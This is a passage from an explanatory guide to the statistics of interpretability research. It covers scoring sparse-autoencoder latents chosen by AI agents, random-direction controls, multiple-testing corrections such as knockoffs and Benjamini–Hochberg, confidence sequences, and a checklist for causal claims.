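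Tan and colleagues compared the submitted latent with one chosen by an expert procedure. They measured how strongly it activated relative to the other latents, how well it separated texts with the concept from texts without it, and how well it steered. A judge model rated the presence of the concept in the steered text from 0 to 4. It also rated unsteered text and text steered in a random direction of the same length. The steering score is

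100 × (steered rating − higher of the two control ratings) / 4

with negative values counted as zero. If the steered text gets 3.0, the unsteered text 0.2 and the random direction 0.6, the score is 60.

| | Separation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert latents | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

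The agents' latents came close to the expert latents at separating texts but were only about half as good at steering. Some errors came from misreading the results of good experiments. In one Portuguese trial, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese and English, then submitted a latent that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). The latent scored zero on steering. The same agent did better with "cat", where it rejected a latent that responded to "copycat" and "catalytic".

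The expert latents are reference points rather than known true answers. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different latent that steered slightly better than the expert's, scoring 88.8 against 85.0, but activated much more weakly. The steering score also does not measure damage to the text. For property listings, Kimi K3's latent produced more of the concept than a more selective alternative, but 52.5% of its outputs were degenerate, compared with 32.5% for the alternative.

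### Random directions and random dictionaries

A random direction of the same length as the concept's direction shows how much any edit of that size would change the output. If a concept's effect is larger than those of 99 random directions, one more random direction would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing the same.

This is a low standard, though. If the output is sensitive to only about 1% of the dimensions in a given context, as Shafran and Geva found, then typically only about a tenth of a random direction's length lies in those dimensions. Many meaningful directions will therefore have larger effects than a random one, whatever they represent. A direction for an unrelated concept, or a latent that is about equally active, is a better control. If the researchers optimised their direction, they should optimise the control in the same way, for instance with shuffled labels.

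The size of an edit doesn't determine its effect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large. They chose the example afterwards to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

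A random dictionary is a control for the whole SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but kept either the encoder or the decoder directions at their random starting values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The partly random SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones at editing facts in RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72) and were nearly as interpretable (0.87 against 0.90).

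These dictionaries were only partly random, because their remaining parts still learned from the data. Even a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have 60% of its length along a new direction learned in training. The results therefore show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's own concepts, not that SAEs learn nothing.

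### Searching through thousands of latents

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 latents whose true average effect is zero, and counts any result significant at the 1% level as a discovery. About 100 of them will pass by chance. If the researcher also tests 50 influential latents and detects 40 of them, the list of discoveries will have about 140 entries, and about 71% of them will be false.

If researchers choose the latents with the largest measured effects, those measurements will overstate the true effects. Among 10,000 latents with no true effect, the highest measured effect will typically be nearly four standard errors above zero, but the same latent's expected effect on new prompts is zero. Researchers should therefore choose latents on one set of prompts and report their effects on another, as Guo and colleagues did.

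The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes about one in a million, and the chance of even one false discovery is at most 1%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of the m p-values is at most kq/m, where q is the permitted share, and counts the k smallest as discoveries. With q = 10% and 40 real discoveries, the threshold is about 0.0004, and about four false discoveries pass it.

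Another approach, called knockoffs, gives each latent a fake competitor. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used it to look for latents associated with sentiment in Pythia-70M:

1. For each latent, generate an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about the sentiment label.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from the latents and their knockoffs together.
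3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's coefficient from the size of its latent's coefficient to get W.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and keep the latents with W ≥ t.

A latent with no association is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one, so the number of negative values can be used to estimate what fraction of the positive ones are false. If 50 latents have W of at least 0.2 and three have W of −0.2 or less, the estimate is (3 + 1)/50, or 8%, where the added 1 makes the estimate more conservative.

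With q = 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 most active latents. The method's guarantee requires knowing the latents' distribution, but Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, which fits sparse activations poorly. Enkhbayar also treats the other 383 latents as noise, but a latent associated with the reviews' labels can miss the threshold if the test is too weak. Above all, Enkhbayar ran no interventions, so the result shows that the selected latents are associated with the labels but not that any of them affect the model's predictions.

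### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running and stop when the effect looks convincing. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they chose the number of prompts in advance, so repeated checking produces too many false discoveries. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends confidence sequences, which have at least a 1 − δ probability of containing the true average at every sample size at once. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version is

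average ± √(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The δₙ sum to δ. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same type of interval with a fixed sample size. A second version, which adapts to the variation in the scores, had a margin of about 0.005 in a test on GPT-2 small.

Dividing δ by 10,000 to correct for that many latents widens the simple margin only from 0.070 to 0.085. The main burden is running the edits, since editing each of 10,000 latents on each of 2,000 prompts takes 20 million runs.

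The interval applies only to the chosen prompts, edits and scores. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed image classifier matched the original 99.0% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The scoring method can also create an apparent effect. Asiaee sets negative recovery scores to zero to keep them within range, so a component that scores +0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half averages 0.05 instead of zero.

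A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter. Most latents have some tiny effect, and with enough prompts a test will detect it. Researchers should compare the effect with the smallest size that would matter, or with the effects of good controls.

### A checklist for claims of causal influence

1. Find out what the researchers edited, what they put in its place, and which output they measured. A correlation or a probe's accuracy isn't enough.
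2. Check that they ran the edit in the original model. A gradient estimate or an effect inside a separate concept model still needs this test.
3. Compare the result with doing nothing, and with control edits of the same size that went through the same search.
4. Ask how many concepts, layers and steering strengths they tried, and whether they corrected for this and measured the final effect on new prompts.
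5. Look at outputs that the concept shouldn't affect, and at whether the text remained fluent.
6. Match the type of edit to the claim. Steering alone doesn't show that the model relies on a concept.
7. Look at the size of the effect and how much it varies between texts, as well as its average.
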